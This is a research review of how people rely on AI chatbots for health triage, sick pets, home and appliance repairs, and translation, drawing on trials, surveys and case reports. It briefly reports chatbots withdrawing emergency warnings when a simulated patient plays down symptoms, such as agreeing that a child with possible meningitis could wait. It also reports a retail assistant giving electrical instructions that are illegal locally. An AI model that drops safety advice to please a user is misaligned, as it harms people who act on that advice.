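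Models did better when they had all the patient's information. Without the extra instruction, they chose the right action in 59% of cases at the final stage, compared with 47% over all stages. This fits the evidence from Bean and colleagues' trial that missing details cause many mistakes. A chatbot's follow-up questions could therefore most help people who have the most trouble describing their symptoms.

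The test may underestimate chatbots somewhat because Hua and colleagues limited answers to roughly 225 words. The limit may have affected 14% of the answers given without the extra instruction, and a cut-off answer loses any questions at the end. No patients took part, so the study doesn't show how often a mixed answer leads to a wrong decision.

### Acting on the advice, or arguing with it

People don't always want to follow good advice, because they may be frightened of hospital, unable to pay, or unwilling to bother a doctor at night. They can argue with a chatbot until the advice changes.

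*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people in India, South Africa and Kenya use through WhatsApp. A language model played patients whose habits and circumstances were based on those of real users. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, but sometimes withdrew their warnings when the simulated patient played down the symptoms without adding any medical information. In one case, a child with an ear infection now also had a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which are possible signs of meningitis. The chatbot agreed that the mother could wait until morning to take the child to a clinic.

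The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does with real patients. The lead authors work for the company behind the testing method, so they have an interest in showing that chatbots need such tests. Still, both the medically trained model and the general-purpose models behaved this way.

Other people's opinions can influence a chatbot's advice too. In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two levels of urgency, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13% of responses when the message said that someone had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. The effect wasn't statistically significant in clear-cut urgent cases. If an older person tells the chatbot that their son said "it's probably nothing", its answer could be a weaker check on the son's opinion.

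### Using a chatbot to prepare for an appointment

Some of the best evidence of benefit is about people who use a chatbot before seeing a doctor and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, ran a trial in Google's health app between November 2025 and May 2026. It included 802 American adults, with an average age of about 50, who wanted to prepare for an appointment.

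The researchers randomly assigned participants to a plain chatbot or a guided one, both built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The guided version asked about the person's situation, explained what to expect at the appointment, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. Participants rated their preparation afterwards, and three doctors who didn't know the study's design reviewed some of the completed conversations.

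| | Guided chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the appointment | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Doctors rated the preparation comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Doctors rated the conversation safe throughout | 93.7% | 96.4% |

The small difference in safety was not statistically significant. The guided chatbot helped people describe the problem, so they didn't have to know in advance which details mattered. Many conversations in Bean and colleagues' trial went wrong at that step.

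The trial compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether either is better than a printed list of questions or no preparation at all. It also doesn't show whether the appointments went better. In a follow-up survey, only 59 people said they had since seen a clinician, and those who had used the guided chatbot were about as likely as the others to have raised the topics they had prepared. Participants who felt prepared may not have been well prepared, since their ratings had no significant correlation with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations.

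People aged 65 and over were more likely to feel confident about making the most of their appointment, after the researchers allowed for which chatbot they had used. This applies to older participants in general and doesn't mean that the guided version helped them more. Everyone in the trial used Google's app on an Android phone and had volunteered for research. Tan and colleagues, who work for Google, acknowledge that these people were probably more comfortable with technology than most patients.

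Even poor advice can start a useful conversation with a doctor. In an article published by Johns Hopkins Medicine, a doctor describes a patient whose chatbot made a dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The chatbot lacked the medical context to interpret the number, but using it had prompted the patient to look at the results and ask a doctor about them.

Randomized trials of how people use chatbots have not tested the latest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than the models in Bean and colleagues' trial, but developers have released much stronger ones since. CARE-Bench and the reply by Fraile Navarro and colleagues cover newer models but did not involve patients. They can show that a chatbot's answers have improved, but not that people now describe their symptoms better or understand the answers.

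### A poisoning case and its limits as evidence

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by doctors at the University of Washington, describes a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself with bromide. He was worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and had asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, he bought sodium bromide online, used it for three months and then arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations.

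The case shows that a person can act for months on what he believes a chatbot told him, without any check that stops him. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that the doctors couldn't verify the conversation, so exactly what the chatbot wrote is unknown. ChatGPT may have given a fluent but wrong answer that recommended sodium bromide as food. Or, since sodium bromide has uses outside the diet, such as cleaning, the man may have applied a correct statement about chemistry to his meals. Better answers would prevent the first mistake, but to prevent the second, the chatbot would have to ask why he wanted to replace chloride.

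A single case also can't show how common such harm is. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information, so even a very rare mistake would harm some of them. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, such as bromide poisoning, which is now very rare. They are much less likely to write about someone who waited two days too long to get an infection treated, or to learn that a chatbot had suggested waiting. Nobody systematically records the cases where a chatbot's advice got someone to hospital in time, either. Published cases can show how harm can happen, but they can't be used to compare harm with benefit.

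### Several medicines, unusual symptoms and memory problems

Bromide poisoning also shows how misleading symptoms can be in later life. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* describes a case, unrelated to AI, of an 82-year-old man whose mind had suddenly declined. He was hallucinating, walking unsteadily and falling. A relative might easily tell a chatbot that he was becoming forgetful and unsteady, which sounds like dementia, and leave out the most important fact, that it had all started within the past two weeks.

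Older people more often have a serious illness without its typical signs, such as an infection that causes confusion but little fever. This is concerning because ChatGPT Health recognised every textbook emergency but underestimated the urgency of many less obvious ones. But the patients in those less obvious cases were 36 and 23, so the study doesn't show how the tool handles unusual symptoms at 80. Having several complaints at once may also cause problems. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* suggests in its title that models give too much weight to the main complaint and too little to later information.

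If *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) is right, a person who first tells a chatbot about tiredness and only later mentions a new medicine could get advice about the tiredness alone. Medicines cause many symptoms that people attribute to illness or age, and the risk of such side effects grows with the number of medicines a person takes.

Two of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases concerned side effects. One patient felt sick and light-headed after starting a thiazide, a common tablet for high blood pressure. The other had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, after long use of anti-inflammatory painkillers. ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable level of urgency in at least 62 of the 64 responses to these cases. This is encouraging, but the test was lenient, since either "within 24 to 48 hours" or "emergency department now" counted as acceptable. Each case also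 centred on one suspect drug, and the message gave the patient's history and medicines in an orderly form.

Real users may not be able to supply that list. Some of the simulated patients that Mittal and colleagues based on users in India took long-term medicines for diabetes or high blood pressure and knew them mainly by colour and shape. Others misspelled the names or gave only part of them. A chatbot can't warn about a combination if the user leaves out some of the medicines, and a confident answer based on an incomplete list may be worse than no answer. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), medication safety is among the subjects Ramaswamy and colleagues plan to study next.

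Memory problems can affect every step that depends on the user, who may forget when a symptom began, lose track of a long answer, or later forget what it recommended. Conditional advice is especially hard to follow. Someone told to go to hospital if chest tightness returns within four hours has to remember both the instruction and the time. A relative or a written note could help, because a chatbot normally doesn't check later whether the person went.

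Researchers could learn more about these difficulties by including the people who have them. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of two emergency triage tools for patients, the raters without medical training were young, healthy graduate students with no chronic conditions. The study recommends that future evaluations include people who differ in age, illness and health literacy.

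## Sick pets and repairs to homes, appliances and cars

When someone asks a chatbot about a limping dog or a noisy boiler, the answer depends on what that person noticed and thought worth mentioning. Researchers have studied questions about pets and repairs much less than questions about human health. Most of the tests score the chatbot's answer but don't track what people decide to do. There is even less evidence on older people, mainly a few survey percentages.

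### Cost pushes some pet owners towards a chatbot

In the RSPCA's *Animal Kindness Index 2026* (2026), a survey by the British animal charity, 10% of UK pet owners reported asking AI for advice. Of those, 62% had used it to check a sick pet's symptoms. Use was highest among owners aged 25 to 34, at 17%, which suggests older owners use it less.

Vets remain the most common source of advice, but 56% of pet owners worry about being able to pay them. One in 20 had turned to chatbots for financial reasons (Webb, 2026, *‘Time bomb’ warning issued over pet owners’ AI use*). Only 52% of owners with incomes up to £20,000 ask a vet for advice, compared with 75% of those on £60,000 or more. In a US survey of 2,000 dog and cat owners, 46% had delayed or skipped care in the past year because of rising costs (Veterinary Practice News, *Report highlights financial barriers shaping veterinary care decisions*).

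Petfood Industry's *Owners using AI to research pet care* reports that when a vet's advice conflicts with AI's, 64% of owners follow the vet and 12% side with AI. The figures come from a survey that a pet-food company paid for. But owners who use a chatbot to avoid a vet's bill have no vet's advice to compare with the chatbot's.

### The owner speaks for the animal

*Evaluating AI Based Veterinary Symptom Assessment Chatbots* points out that pets can't report their own symptoms, so a chatbot usually works from the owner's perception. That perception may already include a wrong diagnosis. An owner who sees a male cat straining in the litter tray may ask about constipation when the cat has a blocked bladder and could die within days. A good chatbot would ask whether the cat has passed any urine, but the owner may not know, especially if the cat goes outdoors.

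In *Can ChatGPT Diagnose my Collapsing Dog?*, Abani, De Decker and colleagues gave an early version of ChatGPT the histories of 20 dogs that had fits or collapsed. It identified all five cases of epilepsy caused by visible brain disease and four of five cases of fainting. It identified only two of five cases of epilepsy without visible brain disease, and none of the five cases of paroxysmal dyskinesia, a movement disorder whose attacks can look like seizures.

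Owners also misjudge urgency without AI. In *To see or not to see the vet*, Farrow, O'Neill and Packer (2026) gave UK dog owners descriptions of common conditions. The British Small Animal Veterinary Association's summary, *What influences dog owners’ decisions to seek veterinary care?*, reports that owners often recognised the condition but underestimated how soon the dog needed a vet. Those who searched for health information online tended to judge better, though they may have been better informed to begin with. The summary calls for research on AI tools.

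The British Veterinary Association says the safest first step is to call a local practice. In Horse & Hound's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are not a substitute for calling the vet*, Lucy Grieve of the British Equine Veterinary Association warns that AI may not recognise when an apparently minor problem is a sign of serious disease, and that diagnosis often depends on examining the animal.

### How good the answers are

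The largest test, *PetQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026), collected questions about dogs and cats from a South Korean website, along with answers from vets whose identity the site had verified. It compared 18 models with the vets on 2,000 text-only questions and 2,000 that included a photo.

An AI judge broke each answer into single facts and scored how well they matched the vet's answer. The best model scored 0.57 out of 1 on text questions and 0.53 on questions with photos. A second AI judge rated helpfulness without seeing the vet's answer and gave the best models about 4.9 out of 5.

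A chatbot can mention something true that the vet left out, and a veterinary expert found only 85 of 100 vets' answers correct, so a score of 0.57 doesn't mean that 43% of the advice was false. The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to name any part of the relevant condition in its answers to 184 of 694 diagnosis questions, yet those answers scored 4.93 for helpfulness, compared with 4.95 for the rest. A program rated the answers, but a pet owner, like the program, has no vet's answer to compare them with.

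People also like how chatbots write about pets. In *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners’ medical questions*, Griot and Ward (2026) showed 201 people two owners' questions, each answered by both a vet and ChatGPT. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 68% of the time, and 88% trusted its answers, compared with 80% for the vet's. The ratings differed most on empathy. Members of the public rated the quality of ChatGPT's answers, but not the vet's, higher than vets and veterinary students did. Griot and Ward didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

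The tests of how well chatbots judge urgency are small. In *Horse Diagnosis and Triage Accuracy of GPT-4o*, the model's most likely diagnosis was quite accurate in most of ten cases, but it sometimes overstated how urgently the horse needed a vet. VetSurgeon's *Vet-AI says its veterinary triage tool outperforms Gemini and ChatGPT* describes the company's test of its own product, in which three vets reviewed replies to 48 simulated enquiries without knowing which system had written them. VetClick reports that triage was correct in 81% of replies from the company's tool, 75% from Gemini 2.0 and 56% from ChatGPT. The company's lead over Gemini is therefore three enquiries at most. All these models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

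### Why human medicines and doses mislead

Paracetamol, a common painkiller for people, is poisonous to cats. Their livers are poor at making the drug harmless, so more of it turns into a substance that damages red blood cells, which then carry less oxygen.

A chatbot could correctly reduce a human dose to fit an animal's weight and still give dangerous advice. A person weighing 70 kg who takes two 500 mg tablets gets about 14 mg per kilogram. The equivalent for a 4 kg cat would be 57 mg, roughly a ninth of a tablet, but cats have fallen ill after as little as 10 mg per kilogram.

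The RSPCA found that searches for "Can I give my dog paracetamol?" had fallen by 8%, and took this as a sign of better awareness. Some owners may have started asking a chatbot instead of searching.

Chatbots can get animal doses wrong even when the drug is suitable. Plumb's (2026), which publishes a veterinary drug handbook and so competes with chatbots, asked ChatGPT about two anaesthetic drugs for a ferret. For one, ChatGPT gave 5 to 20 micrograms per kilogram, but the handbook's range is 40 to 100. For the other, it gave a higher dose than the handbook does.

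An error in a dose matters more than most other errors. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its method for scoring answers written for vets. Each claim gets a rating from 1 to 5 for the harm it could do if wrong, and the method raises that rating to the power of 2.426, so an unsupported claim at level 5 counts about 50 times as much as one at level 1. But the vets and students who rated the claims agreed only moderately about harm, so an owner can't be expected to judge it reliably either.

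### A cat that may have swallowed a tablet

Suppose a man finds his cat beside a chewed packet of painkillers with one tablet missing, and asks a chatbot what to do. Whether he should check a suggestion before following it depends on three things. Checking is worthwhile if:

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

If the advice has a 5% chance of being wrong and a call to a vet costs £30, the call is worth making when a mistake would cost more than £600, assuming the vet would catch it. At a 1% chance, the mistake would have to cost more than £3,000. The man doesn't know the chance of an error, but he can often tell whether a step could do serious harm and whether he could undo it.

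| Suggested step | Can he undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the packet and keep it | Yes | Almost none | He can himself |
| Keep the cat indoors, in sight | Yes | Almost none | He can himself |
| Phone a vet or animal poison line now | Yes | A fee or a needless trip | The person who answers |
| Wait to see whether the cat falls ill | No | Possibly the cat's life | Vet or poison line |
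| Make the cat vomit with salt water | No | Salt poisoning or choking | Vet or poison line |
| Give the cat another medicine | No | A second poisoning | Vet |

He can follow the chatbot's advice for the first three steps. Waiting is less safe, even though he could still phone later, because a delay may make treatment less effective. *Emerging challenges in companion animal toxicology* (Bates, Hovda and Seljetun, 2025) describes the usual first treatment as making the animal vomit and giving activated charcoal, which binds the poison. Both work best before the body has absorbed the drug.

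The advice to make the cat vomit is convincing because it resembles what a vet might do. But a vet would first decide whether vomiting was safe, and then choose a suitable drug.

Many owners would phone a vet anyway. In *Drug use stigma, accidental pet poisonings, and veterinary care*, a survey in Vancouver, pet owners ranked calling a vet clinic as the first thing they would do in a hypothetical drug poisoning. A free phone line makes it worthwhile to check smaller risks too, but only 11.2% of the dog owners in Farrow and colleagues' study had used the free helplines that some insurers provide.

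### Who asks about repairs

Americans trust chatbots more on practical tasks than on health. In the UK, 23% of 2,000 adults surveyed in February 2025 had used AI to look up instructions for home maintenance or repairs, according to HomeServe's *Over 12 million UK adults rely on AI*. The figure was 12% among baby boomers, then about 60 to 79, and 3% in the generation before them. HomeServe sells home repair services, so it has an interest in the subject.

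Estimates for the United States are higher. Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *2 in 5 Homeowners Turn to AI for Home Repair Advice* reports that 32% of baby boomers turn to AI for this advice, but the survey covered only homeowners, who have more to repair. Claims Magazine's *No room for AI when it comes to DIY* (2025) reports that just 1% of people in an Allianz UK survey would turn to AI first for jobs and problems around the home.

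People seem to treat small jobs differently from dangerous ones. In HomeServe's survey, the most common uses of AI were fixing a leaking tap and unblocking a sink or drain, while only 16% would consider using it for tasks like installing a light, thermostat or socket.

### Diagnosing a fault from a description or a photo

A washing machine that won't drain may have a blocked filter, a bent hose, a broken pump or a faulty circuit board. A technician finds the cause by testing one part after another. A chatbot can suggest the same tests, but the user has to carry them out and describe the results correctly.

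A photo can show a scorch mark, an error code or the model number, but not heat, a smell, the voltage in a wire or anything behind a panel. Someone with poor sight or stiff knees may struggle to photograph a label on the back of a fridge, and a person who doesn't know which part matters may photograph the wrong part.

The most detailed test of repair advice is by Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*. They took 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data, and had technicians with over ten years' experience write reference solutions. An AI judge then scored answers from six models.

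GPT-5.4 did best overall, with a safety score of 0.88 out of 1 for computer repairs in English. Safety scores were much lower for phone repairs, with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 all below 0.25. The chatbots often left out warnings about batteries, which can catch fire if punctured. Even GPT-5.4 sometimes described repairs that need a technician without saying where an amateur should stop. It also sometimes recommended disk-repair tools, which can destroy the files the user wants to save, before the user had copied a failing drive.

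More complete answers weren't necessarily safer. But Rahman and colleagues had asked the models to be concise, which may have led them to leave out some warnings. The judge came from the same company as the winning model. The test allowed only one reply, with no follow-up questions, and left out posts that depended on photos. It didn't cover cars, boilers or household wiring, so its scores can't be applied to them.

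### Assistants that look things up

An assistant that can search the manufacturer's manual could match an error code to the exact model instead of guessing from similar machines. But looking things up doesn't guarantee a better answer. When Kim and colleagues gave 18 AI models access to a veterinary reference work, accuracy on text questions improved for 12 of them, but the best score rose only from 0.569 to 0.571. In one case, an irrelevant passage led a model to disregard the photo and give a wrong diagnosis.

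Chatbots can also give instructions for repairs that users may not legally do themselves. Internet Retailing reports that the assistant of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, gave a customer in Queensland six steps for replacing the plug on an extension cord. In Britain anyone may do this, but the Electrical Safety Office's *Don't do your own electrical work* lists it as electrical work, which only a licensed electrician may do in Queensland. Bunnings has the same list on its own advice website, which it names as a source for the assistant's guidance. The company said it had acted immediately to strengthen the system.

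### Mistakes that show at once and mistakes that stay hidden

People who try to fix a leak themselves can usually see if the repair has failed. If they fit a tap washer badly, for example, the tap drips and they can turn off the water. Even so, Which? (2019), a British consumer organisation, found that 76% of the tradespeople it asked had been called in to correct a customer's attempt to fix a leak.

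Other repairs can seem to succeed and still be dangerous. A boiler may heat the house while it leaks carbon monoxide, which has no smell. A loose wire can work for months before it overheats. Brakes with air in the fluid may stop a car on a quiet street but not on a long descent. In each case the repair seems to work, so the user concludes that the chatbot was right.

Figures on amateur electrical work show how serious such mistakes can be, although they don't concern chatbots. Education Authority Northern Ireland's *Electrical Safety* cites a 2016 survey of almost 1,000 electricians, in which a third had seen electric shocks caused by botched DIY and 15% reported that it had caused a fire. Building and Energy's *What you find may shock you* reports that three people in Western Australia died within six years in incidents linked to damaged appliances or DIY electrical work, one while trying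 to repair a spa motor.

Electrical Times' *Dangerous DIY* (2025) reports that 15% of UK adults didn't realise faulty gas or electrical work could cause serious injury or death. People who don't know about this danger have less reason to check a chatbot's answer about such work.

### A circuit breaker that keeps tripping

A circuit breaker cuts the power when too much current flows. The cause may be too many appliances, one faulty appliance or damaged wiring. Another switch in the same box may trip because current is leaking to earth. A user who calls both switches "the fuse" may get advice about the wrong one. A photo of the box would help.

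Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why her kitchen breaker keeps tripping, and it suggests these steps:

| Suggested step | Can she undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug everything on the circuit | Yes | Thawed food | She can herself |
| Reset the breaker once, if nothing is hot, wet or burnt | Yes | Usually small, as it trips again | Electrician, by phone |
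| Plug appliances back in one at a time | Yes | Usually small, for the same reason | The breaker's response |
| Keep resetting it | No, if a wire overheats | Fire | Electrician |
| Fit a breaker with a higher rating | Only if someone notices in time | Fire | Electrician |
| Open the box and tighten the wires | No | A fatal shock | Electrician |

The first three steps are safe enough to take on the chatbot's word if she can reach the box without climbing on a chair and nobody depends on medical equipment on that circuit. They also help narrow down the cause. If the breaker trips only when the kettle and the heater run together, she can use them separately. If it trips whenever she plugs in the toaster, she can stop using the toaster. If it trips with everything unplugged, the fault is probably in the wiring or in something permanently connected, such as an oven, and she needs an electrician.

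Fitting a larger breaker is the most misleading suggestion, because it may well stop the tripping and she would think she had solved the problem. The breaker is sized to protect the cable in the wall, and a larger one can let that cable overheat without cutting the power.

### False customer-service numbers

People often need to phone someone to confirm a step, and AI search sometimes gives them a fraudster's number. Couch-Friedman (2026) explains in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* that criminals break into the websites of universities, charities or public bodies and add documents that list false helplines for well-known companies. Google's AI then finds the number on a respectable website and presents it as the company's own.

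One of the people she interviewed, Marcia Hannon, was travelling with a group in their 70s and 80s and needed to change a Swiss International Air Lines flight. The number on the tickets was disconnected, and the airline's online chat had 47 people ahead of her. Hannon called a number that Google displayed, reached a man who posed as an airline agent, and signed a form he emailed to her. Moments later she learned of a $4,500 charge to her card. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious.

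Other AI tools have the same problem as Google. iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’* describes researchers who asked the AI search engine Perplexity for an airline's official reservation number and got a fraudulent one. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) lists ChatGPT among the affected systems. AI can also give a wrong number when no scammer is involved. In AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, a woman says callers trying to report dangerous drivers to the police reached her husband's phone instead, apparently because Google's AI had made up the number.

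These cases involve airlines, a police force and other services, not repair firms, but someone with a broken boiler is in much the same position as Hannon was, in a hurry and glad that someone has answered. Nobody has shown how often such cases happen. Moneywise reports that Google told WIRED its protections are highly effective at keeping scams out of its AI summaries.

Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* recommends taking a company's phone number from its official website. It also suggests searching for the number a second time, but this is a weaker check because criminals can plant the same number on many sites. For repairs, the guarantee or an old invoice is often a better source, and a person who rarely goes online can use either without a web search.

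## Translation when the user cannot read the result

A translation can read smoothly and still be wrong. Checking it properly requires reading both languages, and people who can do that seldom need a translation. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes inbound from outbound translation. A woman who asks a chatbot to put a foreign tax letter into English is using inbound translation, and can read the English version but not the original letter. If she then asks it to put her reply into the tax office's language, she is using outbound translation, and can't read what she is about to send.

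*Smartphones as a gateway to independence and adaptation*, based on interviews with older Mandarin-speaking immigrants, describes people who use their phones to translate public notices, workplace announcements and road signs. An 80-year-old woman in Montreal sends her daughter a photo when she can't understand a notice on her door. A 68-year-old woman there wants a human translator at the doctor's because she fears that Google Translate's mistakes with medical terms could lead to a misdiagnosis. Other people use the same tools to read the label on a medicine bought abroad, talk to a carer or ask for directions. Some migrants skip translation and write to a chatbot in weak English, which may get them worse answers.

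*Older Migrant Patients and Health Care Professionals’ Experiences With Digital Translation Tools* points out that poor sight and hearing make translation tools harder to use. A person who mishears a spoken translation may not realise they misheard it.

### What readers notice

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, whose average age was 35. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to a lost item. They read four Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two photos matched each one. The first and last translations were correct. Depending on the visitor's group, the middle two contained clumsy English, a harmless change of meaning, or a change that pointed to the wrong photo. In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The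 translation had "write" instead of "stepped on", so a wall of handwritten notes seemed to fit better than a decorated floor.

The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish noticed none of these errors, not even the clumsy English, which English speakers had recognised when the researchers prepared the test. Visitors with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the changes of meaning. Both groups chose the wrong photo more often when the translation was misleading, and their confidence didn't fall significantly. Only the 36 visitors with good Spanish did equally well on all the translations.

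Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations because they had no other way to decide, not because they were confident in them. Museum visitors who learned that a translation had misled them began comparing the Spanish and English texts more, but this helped only those who knew Spanish well. The task was a game, and people who volunteer for research in a museum may read more carefully than most.

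### Errors that change what people do

Some mistranslations are so absurd that the reader can tell something is wrong. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) found that Google Translate had translated "ibuprofen" into Armenian as "anti-tank missile". In Chinese, it changed a warning to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, to one about soybean. The Chinese error is more dangerous because a patient might give up soybeans and keep taking the drug.

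Mistranslating a negation or condition can reverse an instruction and still produce a sentence that makes sense. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Every morning even if you don't have a headache", which became "If you don't have a headache every morning".

Omissions are hard to notice because the remaining text may read well. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a patient who is getting worse. The original said to take two kinds of medicine, but the translation stopped after "I do not feel good." Wrong words can be just as convincing. Another translation said to check the position of a "test tube" before each feeding, instead of the feeding tube in the patient's nose.

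A wrong dose in a translation reads as naturally as a right one. But digits often look the same in both languages, so a user can check "500 mg" or a date against the original without understanding the rest. This doesn't work for instructions written in words, such as "twice a day".

Programs make mistakes when they translate idioms word by word. "Skip a meal" became "jump over" a meal in Chinese, and in Farsi, advice to patients not to blow their nose became advice not to explode it.

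Errors of politeness are less dangerous, but they can harm a relationship. Many languages have different forms of address for a friend, a stranger and an older person, and English "you" doesn't show which one to use. A carer's translated question may sound rude to a woman of 85, and the carer won't know why she is offended. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), professional translators judged Google Translate the least formal of three tools on three of four Portuguese texts.

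### How much quality depends on the language

Most recent translation tests on texts that matter in everyday life use hospital discharge instructions, the written advice patients take home. Language models translate these well into Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5 translated 100 real instructions, and doctors and medical interpreters gave the translations average ratings of 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5. The only low rating came from a reviewer who disliked a term for concussion that is normal in some Spanish-speaking regions. The study did not compare the translations with human ones.

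Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. According to *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, the figures for Russian were about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google, and up to 6% of the Russian instructions contained a potentially harmful error.

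Martos and colleagues compared AI with professional translators on 34 instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle, divided into 148 sections. Other translators scored the results without knowing who or what had produced them. The table gives the share containing at least one error that could affect care:

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, AI | Whole instructions, professional |
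|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The difference for whole Spanish instructions was not statistically significant. The figures also show that a low error rate per section still leaves a fair chance of an error somewhere in a long letter, even when a professional translates it.

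These results are for Microsoft's dedicated translation program, not a chatbot. The hospital had also tried a language model, but its staff preferred the dedicated program, partly because they feared a language model would make things up. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this fear may not always be justified. They tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four short instructions. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful versions of two instructions in Albanian and one in Portuguese, while ChatGPT-4 produced none.

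No tool made a harmful error in Vietnamese in Wu and colleagues' study, whereas Martos and colleagues found many. The texts probably explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues used four instructions of 65 to 109 words that doctors had written for the study, while some of the real ones from Seattle ran to more than 1,000 words. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets" for their report on a large comparison of translation systems.

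Speech is even harder to translate. Feinberg and colleagues took 14 passages from recorded appointments, including the doctors' "ums" and half-finished sentences, and read them into Google Translate's voice mode in early 2026. Trained interpreters translated the same passages. A clinician judged 33% of the app's versions medically wrong, compared with 5% of the interpreters'. The app's error rate was 14% in Spanish and Vietnamese, and 43% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. The figures for single languages are rough because there were only 14 passages per language and few interpreters. In Amharic, the interpreter made three serious errors and the app made four.

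Translation programs have less to learn from in languages with little written material online, and good translations into those languages are even rarer. Taira and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study of Google Translate, which kept the meaning of 94% of instructions in Spanish and 55% in Armenian. Developers have since replaced the chatbots in all these tests with stronger ones that probably translate better, but a user who can't read Somali still can't tell how much better.

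### How back-translation can hide an error

Back-translation means translating the result back into the original language to see whether the meaning changed. Many apps do this with one tap, and it's the obvious check for someone who reads only one of the languages.

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues tested Google Translate on discharge instructions in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (2019). Kurtzman, who reported on the study for the University of California, describes a mistake in translating an order to "hold the kidney medicine". Doctors use "hold" to mean stop taking for now, but the Spanish version told the patient to keep the medication. The Chinese version said to "keep taking" it, according to Medical Xpress' *Google translates doctor's orders into Spanish and Chinese with few significant errors* (2019).

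Suppose that the doctor checks the Spanish by translating it back, and that the program had used the verb *mantener*, which can mean keep, maintain or hold:

| Step | Text | What the reader understands |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor writes | Hold the kidney medicine | Stop taking it for now |
| The app translates | *Mantenga la medicina para los riñones* | Keep taking it |
| The app translates back | Hold the kidney medicine | Stop taking it for now |

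When the Spanish is translated back into English, the doctor sees the original sentence word for word and gives the patient an instruction to do the opposite. This back-translation is hypothetical, but it requires no second mistake, because "hold" is a fair translation of the Spanish verb. The doctor misses the error because "hold" has two meanings in English, and the Spanish gives the patient only the one the doctor didn't intend.

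Back-translation can also lead the doctor to reject a good translation, if the Spanish is right but translating it back introduces errors. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, note that specialists have long criticised the method for both kinds of failure.

### What back-translation does for confidence and decisions

Zouhar and colleagues asked 52 English speakers to write web-form requests, such as a message to a hotel, in a program that translated the text into Czech or Estonian. Participants sometimes saw the result translated back into English and could reword their English until they were satisfied. Native speakers then rated the translations.

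Seeing the back-translation raised the writers' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but it didn't significantly improve the translations. Their confidence was almost unrelated to translation quality, with a correlation of 0.14.

When people with only a back-translation to guide them reworded a message, the translation matched their new English better, by 0.33 points out of 5, but the new English matched the original request less well, by 0.24 points. Rewording made the message easier for the program to translate but changed what it asked for, which cancelled most of the gain.

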